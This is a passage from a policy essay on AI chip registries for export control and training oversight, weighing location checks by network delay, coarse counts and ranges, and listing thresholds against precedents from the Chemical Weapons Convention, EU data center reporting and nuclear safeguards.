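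The number of addresses an agency accumulates depends on whether it deletes them after inspections. Suppose inspectors visit 50 random sites in each round and keep every address. They would hold about 172 of the 500 addresses on average after four rounds, and about 326 after ten. A thief who stole the records after the tenth round would get most of what a full registry contains. If the agency deleted each address once its inspection ended, a thief would find at most 50 at a time. Inspectors may resist deleting addresses, because a list of past visits helps them notice when a site moves.

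If owners sent in chips for inspection, as CNAS proposed, a registry would have almost no need for exact addresses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. The burden looks light, since CNAS's scheme involves 460 inspections a year across a million chips, or about 0.05 percent of them. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that staff already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults.

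To make it harder to send a chip from a forbidden place, BIS could require a well-known courier such as FedEx or DHL. The courier would then know the pickup address, but only for the selected chips. A chip returned by the deadline could still have come from a forbidden place, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours and someone might slip the chip past customs.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

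Officials could also locate the chip directly by measuring how long it takes to respond to a message. This works better than satellite positioning, because satellite signals often don't reach inside a data center and are easy to fake.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip replied. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the one-way trip through fiber takes T milliseconds, the chip can be no more than

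D = 200 × T

kilometers from the landmark. Congestion and winding routes usually make the trip slower. To beat the limit, a smuggler would need a link faster than fiber, such as a laser connection through satellites, which would take a great deal of effort to arrange. A short delay is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, while a long one proves very little.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works through two cases using real network measurements. A message between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so a chip in Tokyo must be within 933 km of a landmark in Osaka, which effectively rules out China. For a chip in Shanghai, the trip to Osaka takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km and a circle that covers much of East Asia, including Japan. The check would fail to show that the chip was in Japan, and officials could start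 asking questions, but it would not show that the chip was in China.

For export control, a landmark is useful if the nearest forbidden territory is farther away than D. This condition is easy to meet in Brazil but hard to meet close to forbidden territory. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there would need a reply within one millisecond. IAPS nevertheless thinks a few dozen landmarks at most would be enough to watch for smuggling worldwide.

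Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). IAPS puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the number of landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports a working system that places its targets within 100 km across much of the area it covers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects the result to be typically no more precise than a country.

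None of these figures is precise enough to identify a building. Light crosses a kilometer of fiber in five millionths of a second, and ordinary network delays are far larger than that. An officer checking whether a chip is still in Japan may need only "Japan" in the registry and a quick reply from Osaka. Neither would help an inspector count the chips at a site in Japan, or help someone overseeing AI training determine whether 50,000 chips form one cluster. IAPS says that detecting large clusters would be impractical if the location were uncertain by more than several kilometers.

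Country-level checks can miss violations even in export control. If a Japanese company secretly sold its chips to a forbidden buyer's subsidiary across the street, the delay would hardly change. The rules restrict who may have the chips as well as where they may be, so officials would still need to check who owns the chips.

#### Faking the delay

A smuggler can easily add delay, but that only enlarges the circle of possible locations. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a circle covering most of the globe would itself be suspicious. Reducing the delay is more useful to a cheat. A private fiber line could avoid the usual congestion and make a chip appear closer than it would over an ordinary connection. An adversary who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements.

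To guard against satellite links as well, officials could assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. But the limit for the Tokyo chip would then grow from 933 to about 1,400 km, enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS estimates that this stricter test might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

Registering exact locations makes it harder to fake where a chip is. IAPS argues that if every chip had a registered location, smugglers would have to register their chips near their true locations, because a small shift in apparent position is much easier to fake than a large one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend registering chips at specific locations for the same reason. A registry that lists only countries loses some of this benefit, because a faked location then only has to be in the right country.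 The loss is slight for large countries far from any forbidden one. In places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where smuggling is a greater concern, it would be worth recording a city or district.

#### Keeping the measurements coarse

The delays are location data. If the registry stored each chip's delays to several landmarks, a thief could draw the same circles as the officials and find a position more precise than the recorded region. To prevent this, the registry could discard the measurements and store only the result, such as "within Japan on March 3".

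*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further by proposing a secure device attached to the chip that could work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. Alternatively, the device could add delay until its answer barely confirmed the region. In both cases the government would never receive the finer detail, so officials could not later check whether a chip had moved from one city to another. IAPS lists such moves among the warning signs officials might watch for.

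Estimates differ on how soon such checks could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a system based on signal delay would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald list it among methods that could be ready in about one year. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The method also can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip can't respond until it is installed. Smugglers who divert a chip before then would escape notice until someone asked why it had never responded.

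### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has already built something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence service estimates where chips are from the time they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). A company official told reporters that the estimates would be about as precise as those from other internet-based location services. In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as optional.

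Nvidia's service is now generally available, and free to owners of its data center chips. It covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Even if all of those chips were abroad, they would equal only about a tenth of the million exported chips that CNAS estimated in 2023, and the number of exported chips has grown since. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

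In its launch post, Nvidia explains that the service's attestation, the cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings, works only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor an H100, from the earlier Hopper generation, but cannot give that proof. A delay measurement is only as reliable as the evidence of which chip replied, so a location report for an H100 would probably be easier to fake.

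Nvidia's service lets customers view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines at the same physical or cloud location. This shows which chips are together, and how many, even when it gives no street address. A government could therefore record only the country of each chip in its own registry while Nvidia's servers held more precise location data on the same chips. To get the benefit of coarse records, the government would also have to limit what Nvidia keeps.

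## Recording ranges and totals instead of exact counts

Hiding a data center's address does little good if its chip count reveals its location, as it would for the one giant site in the example region. A registry could also replace exact counts with a range for each site or only a total for each region. Thieves would then learn less about individual owners, but inspectors would find it much harder to notice missing chips.

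### Four levels of detail

The table shows how a registry could describe the large site in the example region, from the most detailed entry to the least.

| Level of detail | Entry | What a thief learns | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 50,000 serial numbers | The exact count and the identity of every chip | Whether a particular chip is still there or another has taken its place |
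| Exact count | 50,000 chips | Roughly what the owner could train | Whether the number of chips is right on the day of a visit |
| Range | 10,000–100,000 chips | The site's approximate size | Whether the number has left the range |
| Regional total | 73,000 chips in the region | The region's computing power | Whether the total agrees with sales and shipments |

Replacing serial numbers with exact counts is probably a bad choice for export control. Inspectors can no longer sample individual chips or recognize borrowed ones, and a spy or saboteur loses almost nothing, because the count is what they wanted. Replacing counts with ranges gives more protection. A competitor who reads "10,000–100,000 chips" can't tell whether the site could match GPT-4's training compute in about three months or in nine days.

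Regional totals can help inspectors detect discrepancies. Suppose sellers report shipping 80,000 chips into a region and none out, but the owners' total is 73,000. The difference of 7,000 needs an explanation, although the total does not show which of the region's 25 sites to visit. Ranges alone would not reveal the difference, because the 25 sites' ranges add up to anything from 16,000 to 160,000 chips.

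### Ranges in chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has used ranges since it took effect in 1997. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and industry now makes in bulk for plastics. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states must declare every plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. The declaration gives the exact address, the owner and the purpose of production, but it gives the amount only as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

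The boundary at 200 tonnes matches a legal one, because routine inspections cover only sites that make more than that. A compute registry could also match its ranges to legal limits. At the speeds assumed earlier, a site needs about 55,000 H100s to reach 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, the higher of Shavit's two training limits, in 90 days. A regulator could identify the sites able to exceed the limit that quickly if one range ended at 55,000, but not if a single range ran from 10,000 to 100,000.

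Under the convention, production amounts are more confidential than addresses. Other member states can request a list of declared sites with their owners, addresses and chemicals, but the list omits even the production range. However, if a plant made a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons at any time since 1946, states must declare how much the plant made and when, and other members may see the figures.

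A plant that makes 90,000 tonnes a year could divert 80,000 of them without leaving its range. The convention can tolerate this because its inspectors visit these plants mainly to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, the group that includes nerve agents such as sarin. For that they need to know where the plant is and what it makes, but the tonnage hardly matters. In export control, the missing quantity is itself the violation, so the chemical precedent supports using ranges for chips less than it first appears to.

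The convention also requires exact national totals. Each state reports how much of each Schedule 3 chemical it produced, imported and exported, with separate trade figures for each partner country. One country's exports to another should therefore roughly match the other's declared imports. Chip totals reported this way would allow the same comparison while the entries for individual sites stayed coarse. But someone has to add up exact figures to get an exact total, so a thief might find those figures in national files instead.

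### How many chips could disappear within a range

Tenfold ranges would leave a lot of room for smuggling. In the example registry, each site could lose chips down to the bottom of its range, and its entry would still be correct.

| Size of site | Sites | Chips at each | Recorded range | Possible loss at each | Total possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
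| Medium | 90 | 4,000 | 1,000–10,000 | 3,000 | 270,000 |
| Small | 400 | 350 | 100–1,000 | 250 | 100,000 |
| All | 500 | | | | 770,000 |

So 770,000 of the million chips could go missing without making any entry false. That is the worst case, and smuggling on that scale would surely attract attention in other ways. But the loss from one large site would still be serious, because in 90 days 40,000 H100s could perform more than four times as many operations as GPT-4's training required.

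Smugglers could also adapt to the ranges. Emptying three small sites would yield 1,050 chips, but an inspector who visited any of them would immediately see that the chips were gone. Taking 210 chips from each of five small sites would yield the same number and leave 140 at each, well within the range. Inspectors could then visit all 500 sites and find nothing that contradicted the registry. They would also miss chips arriving, since a large site could take in almost 50,000 smuggled chips before its entry had to change.

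Narrower ranges reduce the problem. If the top of each range is r times the bottom, a site can lose at most 1 − 1/r of its chips without leaving its range. That is 90 percent for tenfold ranges and 50 percent for twofold ones. With twofold ranges starting at 100, the example registry could lose up to 376,000 chips this way. Rounding each count to one significant figure would cut that to 95,000, but a competitor would then know that the large site had between 45,000 and 55,000 chips, which is nearly as good as the exact number.

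The position of each range's boundaries matters as well as its width. If counts are rounded to the nearest 100, a small site with 350 chips is recorded as having 400, and losing one chip changes the record to 300. The loss would be noticed only because 350 falls on a boundary. A smuggler who knew the boundaries would look for sites near the top of a range.

### When a total gives away a company's figure

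Statistical offices have long faced a problem they call dominance. If one company accounts for most of a total, the total comes close to revealing that company's figure, even if the table does not name the company.

The large site in the example region has 68 percent of the region's 73,000 chips. Anyone who knows that the region has only one large site can conclude from the total that it holds at most 73,000. If a rival owned all four medium sites, it could subtract its own 16,000 chips and conclude that the large site has at most 57,000, only 14 percent above the true number.

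Statisticians often test for this with the p-percent rule. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe to publish when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

Here the left side is 73,000 − 50,000 − 16,000 = 7,000, which is 14 percent of 50,000. The total fails the test if p is 15 and passes if p is 10. If the four medium sites had different owners, the left side would be 19,000 and the total would pass easily, so the result depends on who owns the other sites as well as on the size of the largest.

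An office can withhold an unsafe total or merge the region with a neighbor. If it withholds only one total, readers can still calculate it by subtracting the other 19 regions' totals from a published grand total. Readers can also learn from changes over time. If a region's total rises from 73,000 to 123,000 chips just after a company opens a data center there, they can infer that the new site has about 50,000.

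Totals can also undo some of the protection that ranges give. The large site's range is 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A thief who also has the regional total can subtract the 6,000 to 60,000 chips that the other 24 sites might hold, which narrows the large site's range to 13,000 to 67,000.

### Europe's data center reports

The European Union already collects detailed reports from data centers and publishes mostly totals. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. Every year, their operators must report the owner, contact details, municipality, floor area, power demand, energy and water use, and the capacity of servers and storage. The purpose is environmental, so the list does not include AI chips.

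The public sees how many data centers each country has and how many fall into each size category, along with their total power demand, energy use and water use, and their average efficiency. The top size category covers everything above 10 megawatts. This hides the size of the biggest sites much better than a tenfold range would, but it puts a site with 8,000 H100s in the same category as one with 200,000.

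The rules deal with dominance only in part. The Commission may publish an average for a type or size of data center in a country only if at least three centers supplied data. National totals have no such minimum, so if only one center in a country reported, the total would be that center's own energy use. Even three centers may be too few for an average, because centers that use more energy count for more. If one center uses 90 percent of the energy at an efficiency ratio of 1.2 and two others share the rest at 1.5, the published average is 1.23, close to the largest center's 1.2.

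A spy could use the confidential reports to estimate chip counts, even though the reports don't include them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates a system's power by multiplying its chips' own demand by 2.03 to allow for other equipment, then adding cooling and other overheads. Its estimates have a correlation of 0.97 with the figures that owners report. The spy could reverse this calculation. If a data center contained only H100s, each would account for about 1.42 kilowatts of computing equipment, so a reported demand of 71 megawatts would mean about 50,000 chips. Size categories can leak information in the same way. If a registry listed a site as having 1,000 to 10,000 H100s, and Europe listed it at 2 to 10 megawatts, the site would have to hold between about 1,400 and 7,000.

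#### The dispute over confidentiality

Article 5 of the regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep data on individual centers confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the clause to Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, which had proposed it in identical terms in early 2024. The Commission's first draft had already limited publication to totals, but the companies also wanted to rule out disclosure through freedom of information requests. The Commission told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

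Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The clause is also in some tension with the law that the regulation supplements. According to a guide from the industry association EUDCA, that law requires countries to make operators publish much of the same information, so what people can see about a center depends on where it is.

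The European Commission has since moved toward publishing a little more. Its draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) would give each center a public label with its name, operator, region and size category, and grades from A to G for energy and water use. The accompanying draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), would keep everything else confidential and exempt centers that serve only defense and civil protection. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) followed on September 21. Telecompaper reported in *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to respond. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

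Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the grades on the labels still hide how much water each center uses and how much it strains the grid. Meanwhile, outsiders are making their own estimates. On December 3, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published figures in *Revealed* for the energy, water and emissions of thousands of European projects.

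According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission privately worries that operators would stop reporting if it published their individual data. A compute registry might face the same risk, but the European figures are weak evidence that secrecy solves it. Only 36 percent of eligible centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, despite a legal duty to do so and a promise of confidentiality. Even fewer might have reported without the promise. A registry with that coverage would be of little use for finding smuggled chips, however precise its counts.

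### Coarse publication and coarse collection

Epoch AI made a similar choice for China in its dataset of AI supercomputers, which is separate from its map of large data centers. The dataset covers about 500 systems, which Pilz and colleagues estimate had 10–20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in March 2025. For systems in China, Epoch AI hides the names and rounds the numbers to one significant figure, so a count of 10,000 chips could stand for any number from 9,500 to almost 15,000.

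The rounding protects Epoch AI's sources more than the supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost the information or began to serve malware. They add that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Publishing less may help keep such information available. The published data are still good enough for broad comparisons, such as the paper's estimate that China had about 15 percent of the computing power in the dataset.

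Epoch AI still stores the exact Chinese data privately and may share it with researchers it trusts. The European Commission likewise holds every operator's full report and publishes totals. Both practice coarse publication, which limits what readers learn. Coarse collection, in which the organization never receives the exact figure, also limits what a thief can steal. The chemical weapons inspectorate does this by collecting production ranges.

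Publishing only coarse figures does nothing to stop a thief who gets into the private files. If the example registry published only regional totals but stored all 500 exact counts, a breach would reveal all 500. The less a government publishes, the more new information a thief gets from a breach. A government may have good reasons to publish only totals, such as protecting trade secrets, but it still has to guard the exact records just as carefully.

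Coarse collection avoids this, but it has the problem of missing chips described above. A registry could recover some of the lost enforcement power with the same cryptographic fingerprints that can conceal addresses. The owner would register a range and a fingerprint computed from the exact count and a long random number, and would reveal both numbers only if inspectors selected the site.

If smugglers took 210 chips from each of five small sites, inspectors who visited 50 random sites would then have a 41 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five and finding too few chips, up from zero. But owners would have to register a new fingerprint whenever their counts changed, and a thief could see from the updates which sites were busy. The agency also couldn't add up counts it had never seen, so it would need exact totals from somewhere else to compare with shipments.

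## Leaving small holdings of chips unlisted

With a listing threshold, owners need not register holdings below a certain size, whereas recording a range hides only part of an entry. Thieves cannot steal the details of an unlisted holding from the registry, but inspectors cannot check them either. In the example registry, most sites are small but most chips are at larger ones, so a threshold could remove four-fifths of the addresses and still cover 86 percent of the chips. A regulator watching for large training runs might readily accept that trade-off, but an export control officer probably should not, because smugglers can find out what the threshold is and keep their holdings below it.

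### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold can apply to a chip's performance, the number of chips at a site, an owner's total across all sites, or the number an owner buys in a year.

US export rules measure a chip's performance by total processing performance, or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. A TPP of 4,800 or more is one of the tests for a controlled AI chip, according to the National Law Review. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, selects chips by type instead. It covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and leaves open whether someone could use those to break an agreement.

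The choice matters most for a firm with many small sites. Suppose a firm owns 12 of the small sites in the example registry, with 4,200 H100s in total, bought at a steady rate of 1,400 a year.

| Threshold | Where the line is | What the registry holds on this firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | TPP of 4,800 | All 12 sites |
| Site size | 1,000 chips at one site | Nothing |
| Owner's total | 1,000 chips across all sites | All 12 sites |
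| Yearly purchases | 1,700 chips a year | Nothing |

The firm has more chips than a medium site, yet a site threshold would leave it out. A limit on yearly purchases would also miss it because the firm spread its purchases over several years. A threshold on each owner's total would catch it, but only if the registry knew which sites the firm owned, including through subsidiaries. A performance threshold alone would catch the firm, but it would also catch every university lab that owns a single H100.

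### The effect on the example registry

| Site threshold | Sites listed | Chips listed | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 chips | 100 | 860,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 chips | 10 | 500,000 | 50% |

If press reports had already revealed the ten large sites' addresses, someone who stole the full registry would learn 490 new ones. A 1,000-chip threshold would cut that to 90, and a 10,000-chip threshold to none, although the thief would still learn how many chips each large site held. The thief could also infer that a company missing from a list of all sites above 1,000 chips had no large cluster, unless it was breaking the rules.

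A shorter list is easier to check. Inspectors who visited 50 of the 500 sites would have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of five false entries. If all five were among the 100 sites that remained under a 1,000-chip threshold, the same 50 visits would give a 97 percent chance. With only ten sites on the list, inspectors could visit each one five times a year.

The gain disappears if the violations move to unlisted sites. Checking 3,000 random serial numbers from the full registry gave a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were missing. If all 1,000 came from small sites that the registry omitted, the chance would be zero, however many checks inspectors made. A smuggler could choose from 140,000 unlisted chips, a number well within CNAS's estimated range for chips smuggled to China in 2024.

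These chips would also be harder to trace. An officer who found one abroad could follow it only to the last holder who had to register it, perhaps a distributor. Shavit's rule makes the most recent recorded holder answer for a missing chip, so the distributor would be responsible for something a customer did. Distributors might respond by keeping good records of their own, which the government could demand when it needed them.

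### What an unlisted site could train

For oversight of training, a threshold is safe if nobody below it can train a model that the law covers. The number of operations that a site can perform is

C = n × s × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed, u is the share of the peak that training achieves and t is the time in seconds. Take a small site with 350 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that training achieves 40 percent of it. In 90 days the site could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 30 percent that Sastry and colleagues assume, the figure would be about 8 × 10²³.

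That is far below most legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the small site would need more than two years to perform that many. The revoked US order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take the site about 23 years.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, would set a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The small site would pass the monitoring threshold in 20 hours and the ban threshold in 83 days.

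A regulator can rearrange the formula to find the largest site it could safely leave unlisted. These figures use the same speed and the same 40 percent.

| Training limit | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 7,900 |

A 1,000-chip threshold therefore works fairly well with a legal limit of 10²⁵ operations, although a site just below the threshold could reach that limit in about ten months. A 10,000-chip threshold would be too high because it would leave out all 90 medium sites, each of which could pass the limit in 72 days.

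Faster arithmetic would lower all of these numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and reach 50 percent of the chip's peak speed. Each chip then does about two and a half times as much work, so the 3,200 chips in the table fall to 1,300. The threshold should also count H100-equivalents instead of chips, or an owner could stay below it by buying fewer, faster chips.

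### High thresholds in US rules

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule to implement this requirement (Federal Register, 2024). Reporting would start at a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. None of the sites in the example registry is that big. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or training runs, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies.

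The proposed definition of a cluster covered machines "transitively connected" by data center networks faster than 300 gigabits per second. Under this definition, if one group of machines has a fast link to a second, and the second has one to a third, all three count as one cluster even if the first and third have no direct link. Owners could not escape the rule by rearranging the cables inside a building, but sites with slower links between them would count separately.

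The rule would have required companies to report every quarter, including any plans for the next six months, but it never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as a proposal in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. By then BIS had collected some of the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models.

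In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips worldwide. An exception for small purchases, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, allowed a company to ship chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, to a single final recipient each calendar year. A government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described such quantities as well below what it takes to train the most advanced models.

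The limit applied to each year's purchases, so a holding could keep growing. After two years at the limit, a buyer would have 3,400 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The exception also gave small buyers only limited privacy. The government would have waived the license but kept a record of the shipment. Exporters had to enter a special code in their electronic shipping declarations, buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the limit, and sales through distributors were excluded.

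The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It formally did so in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also states that the government had never enforced the rule.

The new rule, which has its own threshold, deals with data centers that let companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, or in Macau, use advanced chips remotely. Such access generally needed no license before, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

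An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones. Centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If such customers rented all the chips at two small linked sites, they would have 700 H100s, which is under the limit, but a third such site would put them over it.

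This threshold decides who needs a license, not who must appear in a registry, but the same counting method could work for both. It also covers customers who rent chips, whom a registry of owners would miss. A customer could rent 300 chips from each of ten owners without any of them noticing a large training run.

### A threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times lower than Commerce's. Each country would have to move larger clusters into declared facilities within 120 days and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and quantity of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The register would include every site in the example registry.

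The figure of 16 comes from the proposed limits on training. At the speeds assumed for those limits, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of unlisted chips could therefore do some training that should be supervised, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Few private individuals would have to register, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

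Finding small clusters would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They acknowledge that a threshold of 16 chips would be challenging to enforce, but say it might have to fall to 8. A government that set a threshold well below what it could detect might collect the addresses of honest small owners while learning nothing about dishonest ones.

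One alternative in the draft is to lower the threshold in stages. Countries might declare data centers with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Intelligence agencies would have time to improve their methods before they had to look for small clusters, but a government that wanted to cheat would have more time to hide its chips.

### Exemptions for small nuclear holdings

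The IAEA has long exempted small holders, although in its case the holders are countries. In 1974 it published a standard "small quantities protocol" for states with little or no nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility (IAEA, *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements*, 2006). Most of the usual safeguards did not apply to states that stayed within set limits, according to an IAEA statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The limits come from paragraph 37 of the agency's 1972 template for safeguards agreements. The limit for plutonium is one kilogram, an eighth of the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

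In June 2005 the IAEA's governing board endorsed the view that the protocols were a weakness in the safeguards system. The IAEA reported that they were in force with 76 states at the time. The old text let states hold small amounts without reporting them, as UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material* explains. The agency therefore had little way of knowing whether a state that claimed the exemption qualified for it.

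The board considered two solutions and chose to revise the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. States could still get an exemption, but the new text required them to send an initial report on all their nuclear material and provide design information for any planned facility. The agency also regained the right to inspect them. A state that already had a nuclear facility could no longer use the protocol.

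A compute registry could treat small owners the same way. An owner with fewer than 1,000 chips would file a short declaration, with a contact and a country but no address or exact count, and would agree to be inspected if asked. Inspectors could visit a few exempt owners each year to check that their holdings were small. A thief who stole the declarations would still get a list of names, but much less information than full entries contain. Inspectors would need sales records or other evidence to find owners who filed no declaration.

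### Radioactive sources below the tracking threshold

American rules on radioactive sources provide a more direct test, because investigators have deliberately tried to exploit the threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts sources into five categories. The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes category 1 sources as likely to cause permanent injury within a few minutes. Category 2 sources could do so within minutes to hours. Category 3 sources could do so after several hours but are unlikely to kill. The NRC's National Source Tracking System covers only categories 1 and 2.

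Category 2 begins at ten times the amount that can cause permanent injury. A buyer with two sources that each contained six times that amount would therefore have a category 2 quantity, although neither source would be in the tracking system.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested this in an investigation it reported in 2016. Its staff applied for a license under false pretenses three times. Officials stopped two of the attempts, but the third got a license. The Exchange Monitor reported that investigators could have used it to buy several category 3 quantities that added up to a category 2 quantity, enough for a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material.

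GAO recommended adding category 3 sources to the tracking system and requiring sellers to check these licenses with the regulator until they could verify them electronically. According to a 2025 NRC document, GAO wanted the tracking change made "as quickly as reasonably possible". The NRC replied to the 2016 investigation that it and the states that share its licensing powers already had security requirements for all radioactive material, with more detailed ones for categories 1 and 2. Matching precautions to the danger of each source is reasonable, but it does not deal with a buyer who accumulates several.

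In a later test, GAO used fraudulent licenses to buy radioactive materials and had them delivered to a shell company. Its photographs of the purchases are dated November 2021 and March 2022. Tracking alone might not have prevented this, because a seller who trusts a forged license will still ship the goods. Checking the license with the regulator could stop the first purchase, and tracking would help officials notice if later purchases added up to a dangerous amount. A compute registry with a threshold would need both for small sales, because otherwise a shell company could do the same with chips.

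The comparison probably understates the problem for chips. Someone who wants to combine radioactive sources has to bring them to one place, but chips in different buildings can sometimes work together over a network.

### Splitting a holding

The lower the threshold, the more sites an owner needs to stay below it. Keeping 50,000 chips unlisted would take six buildings under a 10,000-chip threshold, 51 under a 1,000-chip threshold and 3,125 under MIRI's. Each building needs power, cooling, staff and a plausible purpose, so a low threshold makes splitting chips across sites expensive and hard to conceal.

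Splitting chips among sites matters less for oversight of training if the sites cannot train a model together. Slow connections make joint training less efficient but still possible, and better methods may reduce the loss of efficiency. Scher and colleagues therefore count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task over any network. They chose that speed because connections outside data centers are usually slower. They also limit a cluster's total memory, to make it harder to spread a training run across many small groups of chips. Their draft forbids owners from splitting clusters to avoid the rules or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

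Links between sites hardly matter for export control, because a smuggler who takes 200 chips from each of several small sites does not need the sites to work together.

#### Counting by owner

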